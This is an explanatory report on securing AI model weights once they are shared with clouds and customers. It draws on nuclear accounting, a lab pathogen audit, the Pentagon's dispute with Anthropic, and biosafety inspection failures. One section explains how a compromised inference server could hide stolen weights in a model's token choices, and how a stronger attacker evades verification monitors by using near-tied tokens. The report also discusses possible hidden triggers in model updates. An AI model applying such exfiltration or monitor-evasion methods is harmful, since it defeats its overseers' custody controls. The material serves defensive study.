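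### Matching reports for nuclear material

In the United States, the sender and recipient of nuclear material already both report transfers to a national database. Section 74.15 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires this for any transfer of a gram or more of plutonium, uranium-235 or uranium-233 between licence holders. The sender must report the transfer by the end of the next working day, and the recipient must report it within ten days of receiving the material.

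The two reports rarely agree exactly, because no measurement is perfect. Suppose the sender reports 1,000 grams of plutonium and the recipient measures 990. If the typical error is four grams for the sender and three for the recipient, the typical error in the difference is √(4² + 3²), or five grams. The ten-gram difference is twice that, which is enough to justify an investigation.

Comparing quantities can reveal a loss that nobody saw. In April 2005, staff at Thorp, a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in north-west England, found that about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe into a sealed chamber. The accounts had shown less material reaching the plant's measuring tanks than the fuel should have contained. This method can be slow, as the leak had gone on for months before staff found it.

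AI developers could adopt the double reports and the deadlines. Comparing hashes is more exact than weighing plutonium, since there is no measurement error. However, it can't reveal a theft as weighing can, because copying a file leaves the original intact. Matching reports are good evidence of the delivery, but someone still has to search for extra copies.

### Queensland's missing virus vials

In December 2024 the government of Queensland, Australia, announced that its public health virology laboratory could not account for some of its most dangerous samples. The state's health minister put the number at up to 323 vials in a statement to parliament, *Virology Laboratory, Biosecurity Breach Investigation* (Nicholls, 2024). The vials included Hendra virus, which spreads from horses to people and has killed about half of those known to have caught it.

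When a freezer broke down in 2021, staff moved samples to a working freezer without completing the paperwork, according to a report carried by RNZ (2024). The laboratory discovered the gap in August 2023 (Queensland Government, *Crisafulli Government launches Part 9 Investigation into Virology Laboratory breach*, 2024). It could not tell whether someone had removed the vials from secure storage or destroyed them. The public heard about it 16 months after the discovery.

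An official inquiry led by Martin Daubney, a retired judge, reported in September 2025. It found that the samples were unlikely to have been lost or stolen and that nobody could account for them because of poor record-keeping, according to Queensland Health's *Investigation into Public Health Virology Laboratory*. The inquiry found no harm to staff or the public.

Faktyoxla's *Did 323 vials of pathogens, including hantavirus, go missing from Australian lab?*, a fact-check of later rumours, adds that the inquiry found the laboratory had no proper records of what staff moved out of the failed freezer or of what they destroyed in July 2021. The missing samples also included two tubes of hantavirus that staff had probably thrown away before 2010 without updating the register. That error was unrelated to the freezer failure and had gone unnoticed for more than 13 years.

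The inquiry's explanation is plausible. Queensland's chief health officer at the time had said that the viruses would quickly stop being infectious outside a freezer, and that staff had most likely sterilised the vials without recording it properly. But the inquiry could only say "unlikely", because there were no records to settle the question.

The inquiry recommended a new storage register, starting with an audit and reconciliation of the stock, as well as regular checks of the records and a written procedure for freezer failures. Queensland Health accepted all of this, but its *Public Health Virology Laboratory Investigation Report Response* made new electronic systems subject to available resources and value for money. That condition seems to cover the register, the recommendation that most directly addressed the cause of the problem.

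Data centres can lose track of copies in the same way. If a storage system fails at night, engineers will move its contents to whatever machines have room, and they should not have to wait for approval. They should record the move within a day, and the custodian should reconcile the copies with the records before anyone discards the failed discs, which may still contain readable weights.

### Copies that nobody recorded

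Matching registries, logs and discs show only that the two sides have accounted for the copies they know about. An employee who copies the weights to a private drive through an unmonitored port leaves no log entry and no file on any disc the custodian searches. A thief can also hide a copy on a disc the custodian does search by encrypting the file or changing a single weight, which gives the file a new hash.

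A custodian can search for copies in two independent ways and use the overlap to estimate how many it has forgotten, as ecologists do to count fish in a lake. Suppose a search by hash finds 20 copies, a review of storage bills finds 15, and 12 copies appear in both. The review found 12 of the hash search's 20 copies, or 60%, so its 15 copies are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 25. The two searches together found 23 different copies, so about two are probably still missing. This estimate includes copies that the searches missed by chance, but not copies that somebody deliberately hid from both.

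Confidence that no hidden copy exists must rest mainly on how hard it would have been to make one. A clean log from a link is fairly strong evidence if the weights can leave only through that link and a separate team measures everything that crosses it, but it is very little evidence if forty administrators can plug in a drive.

### Limiting outgoing data

Limiting how fast data can leave a network makes it harder to send out an unrecorded copy of a model. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to transfer. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data when it tightened security around Claude Opus 4, and *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists output limits among its measures against theft.

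A text service can work within such a limit. At roughly four bytes per token, one megabyte per second carries 250,000 tokens per second, enough to send 5,000 people 50 tokens per second each. A video generation service would need far more.

The limit has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes, because ten links at one megabyte per second each would let the same model out in about 28 hours. A thief can also cut the 11.6 days to 5.8 by compressing each weight to half a byte. A limit only delays a theft, so it achieves nothing unless someone notices the unusual traffic before the transfer finishes. A thief might use only 5% of the allowance, hoping the traffic looks like normal variation. The theft would then take about 231 days, by which time open models may have caught up with the stolen one.

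### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls the server that runs a model can hide stolen data in the model's answers instead of sending suspicious files. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random from several plausible ones, and the thief can use those choices to encode the data. For example, the server might write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and decodes them. This is a form of steganography, or hiding a message inside an innocent one. The answers read normally, and the amount of outgoing data doesn't change.

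*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes rerunning prompts on a trusted server with the same random numbers. Two honest servers should choose nearly the same tokens. Small differences remain because processors round numbers slightly differently, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. The researchers therefore estimated how much disagreement rounding could explain and treated anything beyond it as suspicious. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, their detector cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the original amount, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long.

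That can make an otherwise practical theft pointless. Suppose a thief controls a service that produces a trillion tokens a day and can hide one bit in each. The thief could take 125 gigabytes a day, or a terabyte in eight days. With the detector in place, the same theft would take at least 1,600 days, more than four years.

False alarms are still a problem. At a rate of 0.01%, checking a million honest tokens would produce about 100 of them. If staff learn to ignore isolated alarms, a thief who works slowly could go unnoticed.

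*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this by combining weak evidence from many responses into one running score, called an e-process. In a simplified example with invented figures, the score starts at 1, 5% of an honest server's responses fail to match the trusted server's, and an attack would raise this to 10%. The monitor multiplies the score by 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2 after each mismatch and by 0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.947 after each match. For an honest server the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, which is almost exactly 1, so the score does not tend to rise. The chance that an honest server's score reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. During an attack the score grows by about 2% per response and typically reaches 100 after about 220 responses.

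The researchers tested their method on four models against two kinds of attacker. The weaker attacker doesn't know the random numbers the trusted server will use. The stronger one knows them and hides data only where two tokens are nearly tied, so that the mismatches look like rounding. That attacker is harder to catch but has fewer places to hide data. The limit on false alarms holds only if honest traffic behaves as it did during calibration. A software update that changed the rounding could invalidate the limit, so an operator should recalibrate after each update.

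Both methods need a trusted server with its own copy of the weights, which is one more copy to register and guard. The sender could run that server, since it already has the weights. But the recipient would then have to share its users' prompts with the sender, which a bank or a weapons laboratory may well refuse to do.

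## Keeping control while another organisation holds the weights

Once a copy of the weights is on another organisation's hardware, five groups can affect it: the developer's staff, the cloud company's administrators, contractors in the data centre, the customer's administrators and the government of the country where the hardware is located. Some limits on these groups are technical, so the system itself would stop people from breaking a rule. Other limits are promises, which work only while people are willing to keep them or fear the consequences of breaking them.

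| Who | What their position lets them do | What only a promise or the law prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Build new versions; refuse keys, if the developer runs the key broker | Putting unwanted behaviour into an update |
| Cloud administrators | Manage machines, storage and networks; switch the service off | Copying the weights, unless the hardware shuts them out |
| Data centre contractors | Touch machines, swap drives, cut the power | Tampering with a running machine |
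| Customer's administrators | Almost anything on their own hardware; in a cloud account, decide who may send queries | Extra copies and forbidden uses |
| The state | Seize machines; order people to hand over keys or stop a service | Using the weights for purposes its own law forbids |

Technical controls can enforce a promise not to access the weights. Encryption prevents a contractor who takes away a failed drive from reading the weights on it, and a trusted execution environment protects them, less completely, from a cloud administrator.

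Encryption is least useful against a state, which can order someone to produce the key. A state can also pressure the developer directly, in ways that no arrangement of keys would prevent. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without its usual restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

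### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that a developer's weights are no more secure than its compute providers. He was criticising Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules. Version 2.2, from May 2025, aimed to make models under its ASL-3 security standard "highly protected" against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.

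Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would too, so Habryka inferred that the weights were in a large number of ordinary data centres. He thought a senior executive at one of these companies could send an espionage team into the building, have the access records altered and give the team as long as it needed with a running machine, and that a competent team would then get the weights without much difficulty. He cited a paper by Anthropic on measures that would make such an attack close to impossible, and said that most of them weren't yet standard in data centres. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

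Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A critic replied that theft would be a felony and that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain. Both points are fair, but they concern motive, and the policy promised protection against a type of attacker regardless of motive.

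Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, answered that the policy didn't cover Habryka's scenario because the May 2025 update had excluded "sophisticated" insiders.

That update defined a basic insider as one without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. Anthropic promised strong controls against basic insiders only. The disagreement was about who counted as an insider, which the policy did not clearly define. Habryka and the people he consulted took the term to mean Anthropic's own staff, while Karnofsky thought it naturally included people at partner companies.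 Habryka estimated that this wider reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 he had expected.

Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He said that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people with that authorisation, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to systems instead. His reading helped Habryka's case, because a data centre executive who can reach the machines but isn't authorised to see the weights would not be a sophisticated insider. The policy's promise would therefore cover a theft by that executive. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite hard to extract the weights, but said he wasn't personally confident of this.

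A commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can get into a customer's running machine. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The review is good evidence that the system protects against a rogue administrator, but much weaker evidence that it protects against Amazon itself, because Amazon designs the hardware and maintains its software, and in Habryka's scenario the order comes from the company's leadership.

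Habryka had the better argument about the wording, and Anthropic probably had the better one about the danger at the time, though nobody outside the companies can settle whether the theft would have worked. The general claim that weights are only as secure as the provider holds when the provider's staff can read them, but good hardware protection makes the weights less dependent on the provider's security. Even when staff can read the weights, the claim understates the risk to a developer with three providers, because the developer is exposed to a failure at any of them.

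Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the version after 2.2, and that including so much specific detail had probably been a mistake. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, so the May 2025 definition should not be read as its current promise. Anthropic's weights have very likely since spread to the data centre it rents from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. That makes Habryka's scenario easier to imagine than it was with Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic. No such theft is publicly known, though one could easily go unnoticed.

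A developer can avoid this kind of dispute by naming in its policy every organisation whose machines hold its weights, and stating whether it claims protection against each organisation's administrators, executives or neither.

### Three ways to host the same model

The control a developer keeps depends mostly on who operates the machines. The developer can rent cloud machines and run the model itself, let the cloud company run the model as one of its own services, or deliver a copy to a customer's isolated network.

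| | Cloud account run by the developer | Service run by the cloud | Copy on the customer's isolated machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who patches the software | Developer, with the cloud patching the layers underneath | Cloud | Customer |
| Who sees misuse | Developer | Cloud, and the developer if the cloud passes it on | Customer |
| Who changes safeguards | Developer, at any time | Cloud for filters around the model; developer for the model itself | Customer, which also decides whether to install a new model |
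| Who approves fine-tuning | Developer | Developer by contract, through tools the cloud runs | Developer on paper, customer in practice |
| Who can stop the model | Developer or cloud | Cloud, at the developer's request or on its own decision | Customer, unless the developer controls a key the model needs |

A developer with its own cloud account can act quickly, as Anthropic did when it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The cloud company can also stop the model by disconnecting the machines, but it can't easily change how the model behaves.

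When a cloud provider runs the service, responsibility is divided and problems take longer to fix. In 2025 the CDC was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its legitimate prompts because of a safeguard that made sense for the public. Anthropic couldn't fix this alone and had to work with outside partners and the government to give the CDC a version suited to its work. The court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

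A cloud company can detect some misuse without reading anything private. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that billing records and basic data on hardware use probably reveal whether a customer is training a model or only running one, and how much computing it has used. A customer whose agreement forbids fine-tuning would have trouble hiding a large training run from the provider, though a small one might not stand out. The provider also can't tell what data the customer trained on without access to the customer's code and data, so it could confirm that the customer had retrained a model but not whether somebody had removed the safeguards.

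The California court's order contains the clearest public account of what a developer can do after it hands over a model. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through partners' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything. Anthropic also can't patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. Most of this comes from a statement by Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in showing that the company had no control, but the government did not dispute it.

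Anthropic's limits on how the military could use Claude Gov were purely contractual. If an officer had used the model for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic would have had no direct way to find out.

### The Pentagon's objection

Senders usually worry about what a recipient might do with their model, but the Pentagon worried that Anthropic might interfere with Claude, which the military had come to depend on.

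The Pentagon and Anthropic had worked together without recorded security concerns. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

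Anthropic refused for the final time on February 26, 2026. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. In early March he formally designated it twice, each time under a different law.

The reasons for the designation came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also relied on an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked the incident to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the incident was a misunderstanding,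 and its chief executive told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

In court, the government's stated concern soon shifted from remote shutdown to updates. On March 17, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or switch off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and said that real-time access was not its true concern.

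The concern about updates is more reasonable, because a military user can keep running an old version but will soon want a better one, which only the developer can supply. Judge Gregory Katsas made this point at the appeals court hearing in May, saying that AI in three months' time would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Testing helps, but a model could behave well in every test and still misbehave in response to a rare trigger.

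However, the same is true of every closed model the Pentagon might buy instead, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether the Pentagon could trust the company. The government's main evidence was a refusal Anthropic had made openly, but a company planning to sabotage its customer would have had good reason to sign the contract and say nothing.

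### Two courts and two laws

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California set aside one of the designations, though the Pentagon remained free to buy from another supplier. The law behind the designation defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin ruled that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and not properly considered milder measures. She noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, and that it had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a fault introduced by Anthropic.

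*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), an America First Policy Institute statement, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't by itself make the first one a saboteur.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation two to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas wrote for the majority that no bad motive is needed, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic had said it had no remote kill switch. The court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version,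 and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate deception, not an honest restriction on use, because the law lists it alongside verbs such as "sabotage". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that took part in the case, also criticises the ruling for leaving contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

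The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts do disagree about free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

Therefore, only the designation under the 2018 law still stands. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive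 Panels Before*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

### Which powers the sender should keep

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes retained control a legal risk as well as a safeguard for a sender of weights, at least in US defence work. If the model needs a key that the sender must renew, the sender can stop the model remotely by refusing. This power fits the majority's definition more directly than anything Anthropic had, because a refusal would immediately deny the customer the model's function. A sender that wants to supply the Pentagon may have to give up that power or let the customer control it.

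The sender should always keep the power to approve extra copies and onward transfers. This protects the weights without interfering with the customer's work, and the customer can easily check it, because each refusal blocks a copy that does not yet exist.

Who holds the power to stop the model should depend on what relies on it. A company that uses a model to draft advertisements can tolerate a sudden halt, so the sender can keep the stop control. A hospital or an army may not be able to tolerate one. For these customers, a safer arrangement is to give the control to a named officer on their own staff, who agrees in advance to use it if the weights are at risk. The sender then has only the officer's promise, so it should send weights to these customers only if it would trust them without any stop control.

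A delay before a refusal takes effect can protect both sides. Suppose each permission lasts 30 days and the customer renews it every seven days. If the sender refuses a renewal, the customer still has 23 days to object or move to another model. A thief inside the customer's network would have the same 23 days, so the agreement should allow a faster stop for a confirmed theft. The faster stop should require a second approval from someone outside the sender, such as a neutral company that runs the key broker. The broker should give the customer a signed record of every refusal and the reason for it, so that the sender can't later describe a commercial dispute as a security emergency.

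A customer told that there is no remote stop can test that claim by disconnecting the system from outside networks and running it for several weeks, with the clock set forward for part of that time. If the model stops, something in the software depends on the sender or on a date. The test can't find a trigger hidden in the weights.

Only the sender can make new versions, but the customer should decide when to install them. The customer should keep the previous version until the new one has proved reliable, even though this means guarding two copies. A daily fingerprint check will show whether anyone has changed the files. Before switching, the customer can run both versions on the same tasks, including some the sender has never seen, and ask the sender to explain any new refusals. For work that can't stop, a model from a second supplier offers better protection than more testing, because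 the two models are unlikely to share a hidden fault.

The sender rarely needs to read the customer's prompts. In a hosted service, it may need to read some to catch misuse, and a log the customer can read should record each time the sender's staff do so. On an isolated network, the customer's reviewers can examine the risk scores and report serious cases to the sender without revealing the prompts. This gives the sender weaker evidence than reading the prompts would, but a customer with classified work is unlikely to accept anything stronger.

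Limits on use are the hardest controls to keep, because the sender can't enforce them on the customer's machines and often can't see whether anyone breaks them. They are still worth writing down because an honest customer will follow them, but the sender should not reserve the right to decide individual cases during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon phone them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. The Pentagon took the offer as a claim to a place in the chain of command. The two sides can avoid this by agreeing on exceptions in advance, in terms that an officer can apply without calling anyone.

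## Inspecting whether the records are true

An inspector visiting a company that holds a model's weights can check whether a procedure exists, whether staff follow it and whether it works. Suppose the company requires staff to register every new copy. The inspector can read the rule to confirm that it exists, and compare the registry with the discs to see whether staff follow it. To learn whether the rule works, the inspector has to find out if the company would notice an unregistered copy. Reading the rule takes by far the least effort. Inspectors of US military pathogen laboratories relied heavily on this kind of check, and they missed more than a decade of live anthrax shipments from Dugway Proving Ground.

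### What the inspectors at Dugway looked at

The U.S. Army's 2015 investigation found that inspectors read written procedures and checked the structure and cleanliness of the laboratories, but did not review the protocols for producing killed anthrax. Inspectors came only every two to three years. Laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and tended to cut back their work with select agents, so inspectors saw less of that work.

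Dugway had a biological committee that met every quarter, and researchers needed its approval for new projects, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Biological Safety and Security Implementation* (2016). An inspector who asked whether Dugway had scientific review would have learned that it did. But a Pentagon review found that Dugway had used protocols that no outside scientists had validated for their purpose.

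The inspector general, the Defense Department's internal watchdog, had announced its evaluation six months before anyone discovered the live anthrax. It found problems well beyond Dugway. Some laboratories were inspected irregularly or never, while others had several overlapping inspections. Some laboratories used unvalidated protocols, and managers had left significant faults uncorrected. The Army inspected every 24 months, and the Navy and Air Force every 36. The Air Force team had no full-time specialist in biological materials and borrowed experts, some of whom specialised in other fields. One experienced researcher said that inexperienced inspectors only worked through checklists drawn from the regulations.

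None of the military services had a formal process for checking that a fault stayed fixed after inspectors had closed it. Dugway received a failing result in 2011 partly because of problems with inactivating, shipping or transferring pathogens, but a later Army inspection there did not review the protocols for any of these. The DoD Inspector General also watched Navy inspectors at an overseas laboratory that had temporarily shut down after a critical report in 2012. The inspectors did not examine all the faults in that report.

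The inspectors have a fair defence. Even the inspector general thought it unrealistic to expect a team that visits for a few days every few years to validate all of a laboratory's protocols. The Federal Select Agent Program told GAO that laboratories are responsible for validating procedures. Officials at APHIS, the Agriculture Department agency that helps run the programme, added that inspectors can easily see whether a door has a lock, but measuring whether staff work safely is harder.

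An inspector can test whether one important protection works without validating everything. Army investigators who visited Dugway for five days in August 2015 sampled the laboratory environment and found contamination outside the primary containment barriers. CDC inspectors returned the following week and suspended Dugway's registration for anthrax on the second day of their visit, and for all other select agents three days later. Dugway had failed to carry out its own sampling programme. Nobody knows whether samples taken in earlier years would have found anything, but they would have tested the containment itself, which reading about it could not do.

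### Corrections that existed on paper

The Army's investigation led to 35 recommendations for improving its science and institutions, not counting those about individual staff. By March 2018, the Defense Department reported that it had carried out 18 of them and was working on the other 17. But GAO pointed out that September that the department had no way to measure whether the changes were having any effect. The department's oversight office monitored whether people had done what they had agreed to do, but neither it nor GAO had evaluated whether this had solved the original problem.

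GAO suggested copying a tool that the department used for its nuclear forces. For each recommendation, the tool recorded the underlying problem, the office responsible, the deadlines and a measure of success. For Dugway's anthrax, one measure could have been the share of irradiated batches in which an independent laboratory still found live spores.

GAO later closed its recommendation as implemented. Its evidence included new directives, working groups, joint inspections, quarterly updates and a strategic plan with measures for each task. Joint inspections can show what laboratories do in practice. Most of the other evidence shows that the department had set up a system for managing the problem, which is weaker evidence that laboratories were less likely to ship live anthrax.

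The inspector general made a similar mistake and then caught it. In February 2019 it closed all 13 recommendations from its 2016 evaluation after reviewing a new Pentagon directive, but later that year it checked what had happened. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Followup Evaluation of Report DODIG-2016-078* (2020), four of the 13 should not have been closed. One had called for each laboratory to have its own scientific review. An official said the directive required this, but the directive required only an external review panel.

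The follow-up also compared the oversight office's list of faults with the original inspection reports. The office was tracking only 125 of 226 faults. Its list included nothing from CDC's inspections between September 2017 and September 2019, when CDC reported 97 problems. A manager who read only the list would have thought the laboratories were in much better condition than they were. After the DoD Inspector General pointed this out, the office moved its records to a new database and added the missing CDC results.

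A report that marks the registry of copies as "implemented" could easily mislead a developer's board. The board should also ask how many unregistered copies the last search found, how long they had existed and whether anybody outside the registry team had checked those findings.

### Inspectors who belong to the same agency

CDC and APHIS own some of the laboratories they regulate. In 2017, GAO concluded that the select agent programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. The agencies had tried to manage this conflict through a written agreement. Under an amendment to it, CDC was supposed to lead inspections of all Agriculture Department laboratories from March 2015. APHIS, which is part of that department, still led at least three of these inspections later that year. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment.

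Requiring independent inspectors can exclude the people who best understand a laboratory, because they often work for the agency that owns it. Programme officials valued having CDC and APHIS scientists nearby to explain unfamiliar equipment. The inspector general suggested that scientists from one military laboratory could review another's protocols, while formal inspection teams excluded anyone in the inspected laboratory's chain of command. Evaluators of AI models could similarly borrow engineers from a company with no stake in the transfer.

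Many of GAO's experts also thought inspectors spent too long counting vials, which does little to prevent theft. Some laboratories complained that inspectors checked whether a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. Counting drives and correcting names in a registry of model copies would be an equally poor use of inspectors' time.

After GAO's review, the programme adopted a joint procedure in December 2017 under which CDC leads inspections of APHIS laboratories and APHIS leads inspections of CDC laboratories. An outside review in March 2019 made eight further recommendations on independence. By September 2020 the programme was scheduling inspections according to each laboratory's size, agents and past faults, and GAO eventually closed all 11 of its recommendations. These changes are improvements, although much of the evidence for them came from the programme itself. Two agencies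 that inspect each other have some reason to be lenient, whereas in Great Britain an independent health and safety agency does the inspections. Scheduling based on past faults also can't account for faults that earlier inspectors missed.

The programme's present regulations have always allowed it to inspect without notice, and in February 2017 it decided to make all visits between registration renewals unannounced. Surprise visits are harder to prepare for, but they may still miss a short violation. Suppose an inspector visits on two random days a year and a company keeps an illegal copy for 60 days. The chance that at least one visit falls in that period is 1 − (305/365)², or about 30%. Inspectors therefore also need logs covering the days between visits.

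Inspectors also need to report quickly. In 2016 the CDC took between 4 and 224 working days (more than ten months) to issue its inspection reports, and about 27% missed the 30-day target. A ten-month wait would be far too long for a frontier model.

### Five tests for model weights

The failures in pathogen oversight suggest testing custody by trying to make it fail. An inspector could run the following tests at a recipient's site, with the sender's cooperation:

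| Test | Evidence | Pass condition | Likely way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose registered copies at random and locate them | Fingerprints computed from the chosen discs | Every copy is where the registry says, with the right custodian and version | Copying a file into place after the draw |
| Search storage for unregistered files | A full list of discs and large files, with results for planted decoys | The search finds every decoy, and the custodian can explain every other large file | Disconnecting a disc or leaving it off the list |
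| Request a key from an unapproved machine | The key broker's answer, log and alerts | The broker refuses and alerts staff, but still serves an approved machine | Directing the inspector to a separate test broker |
| Compare both parties' logs | Logs that each party sends directly to the inspector | The logs agree, or independent records explain each difference | Editing one log to match the other |
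| Run an unannounced recall drill | The times of the order and the shutdown, and an attempt to use the copy afterwards | The copy stops by the agreed deadline, cannot restart and has no unexplained backups | Keeping one well-prepared copy for drills |

The inspector should choose which copies to check at random, because a custodian who chooses them will pick ones with accurate records. If a registry lists 200 copies and 20 entries are wrong, checking 20 entries at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If only two entries are wrong, the chance falls to 19%. A sample with no errors is therefore good evidence against widespread carelessness but poor evidence against a single false entry. The custodian should give the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole registry before the sample is drawn, so that nobody can change an entry afterwards without being detected.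 The inspector should also have each chosen machine disconnected from the network before reading the file, so that the machine cannot fetch it from somewhere else.

An inspector who checks only registered copies cannot find unregistered ones. Accountants deal with the same problem by tracing items from the stock list to the shelves and from the shelves back to the list. For weights, the inspector should also pick machines at random and check whether the registry lists the weights on them.

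A search for unregistered files is convincing only if the inspector knows how much it misses. The inspector can work with the custodian's senior management and the sender to plant harmless decoys as large as the model's files, without telling the people who will search. Some decoys should have misleading names, and others should be compressed or encrypted. If the inspector plants ten decoys and the team finds them all, the inspector can be 95% confident that the search finds at least 74% of similar files, because a search that found only 74% would find all ten just 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A dishonest custodian could still unplug a disc before the search, so the inspector should compare the list of discs with records of what the custodian bought and destroyed.

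To test the key broker, the inspector should use a machine that isn't on the approved list to request a real model's key. The inspector should then make separate requests with altered software, an expired permission and an old attestation, since a broker may detect one fault and miss another. A request from an approved machine must succeed on the same day, because a broker that is switched off would refuse every request. The sender's log can confirm that the requests reached the broker that guards the weights and not a stricter one set up for visitors. If the broker wrongly releases a key, the sender should replace it and encrypt the model again.

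The inspector should collect the two parties' logs separately before comparing them, so that neither party can adjust its own after seeing the other's. Matching logs are still weak evidence if both fail to record the same kind of event. The inspector can test for this by making a test copy at a time only the inspector knows and looking for it in the logs. If it is missing, the logs could have missed other copies too. The inspector should also compare activity in the week of the visit with activity in the month before. If 40 machines normally renew keys and only 30 do so during the visit, the company may have cut back its operations, as the pathogen laboratories did.

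A recall drill tests whether people can act on the registry under pressure. Without warning, the sender orders the recipient to stop one copy, which the inspector has chosen at random. The recipient must find the copy and its backups, stop it from running and make sure it can't get a new key. The inspector then sends the copy a prompt, because a "suspended" status on a screen doesn't prove that the model has stopped answering. The parties should agree in advance which services are exempt, since a surprise shutdown could harm a hospital's patients. Exempt services need a spare copy for the drill, although success with a spare is weaker evidence that staff could stop the main one.

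Inspectors should repeat failed tests after the custodian reports a correction, and again some months later. They should also vary the tests, because staff who know that every decoy is two terabytes will learn to look for files of that size. These precautions make inspections more expensive and disruptive, so it would be reasonable to save the full set for the most capable models and for recipients with many copies. At a classified site such as Los Alamos, the inspector would probably need a permanent post, because nobody can arrive unannounced.

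### What the law lets outsiders check

Most current laws on frontier AI require developers to explain how they protect their models, but only some allow anyone else to check whether the explanation is true.

| Law | What the developer must publish or provide | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | The attorney general can enforce the law, but it requires no regular audit |
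| New York's RAISE Act | A similar public framework | State officials, again with no annual independent audit |
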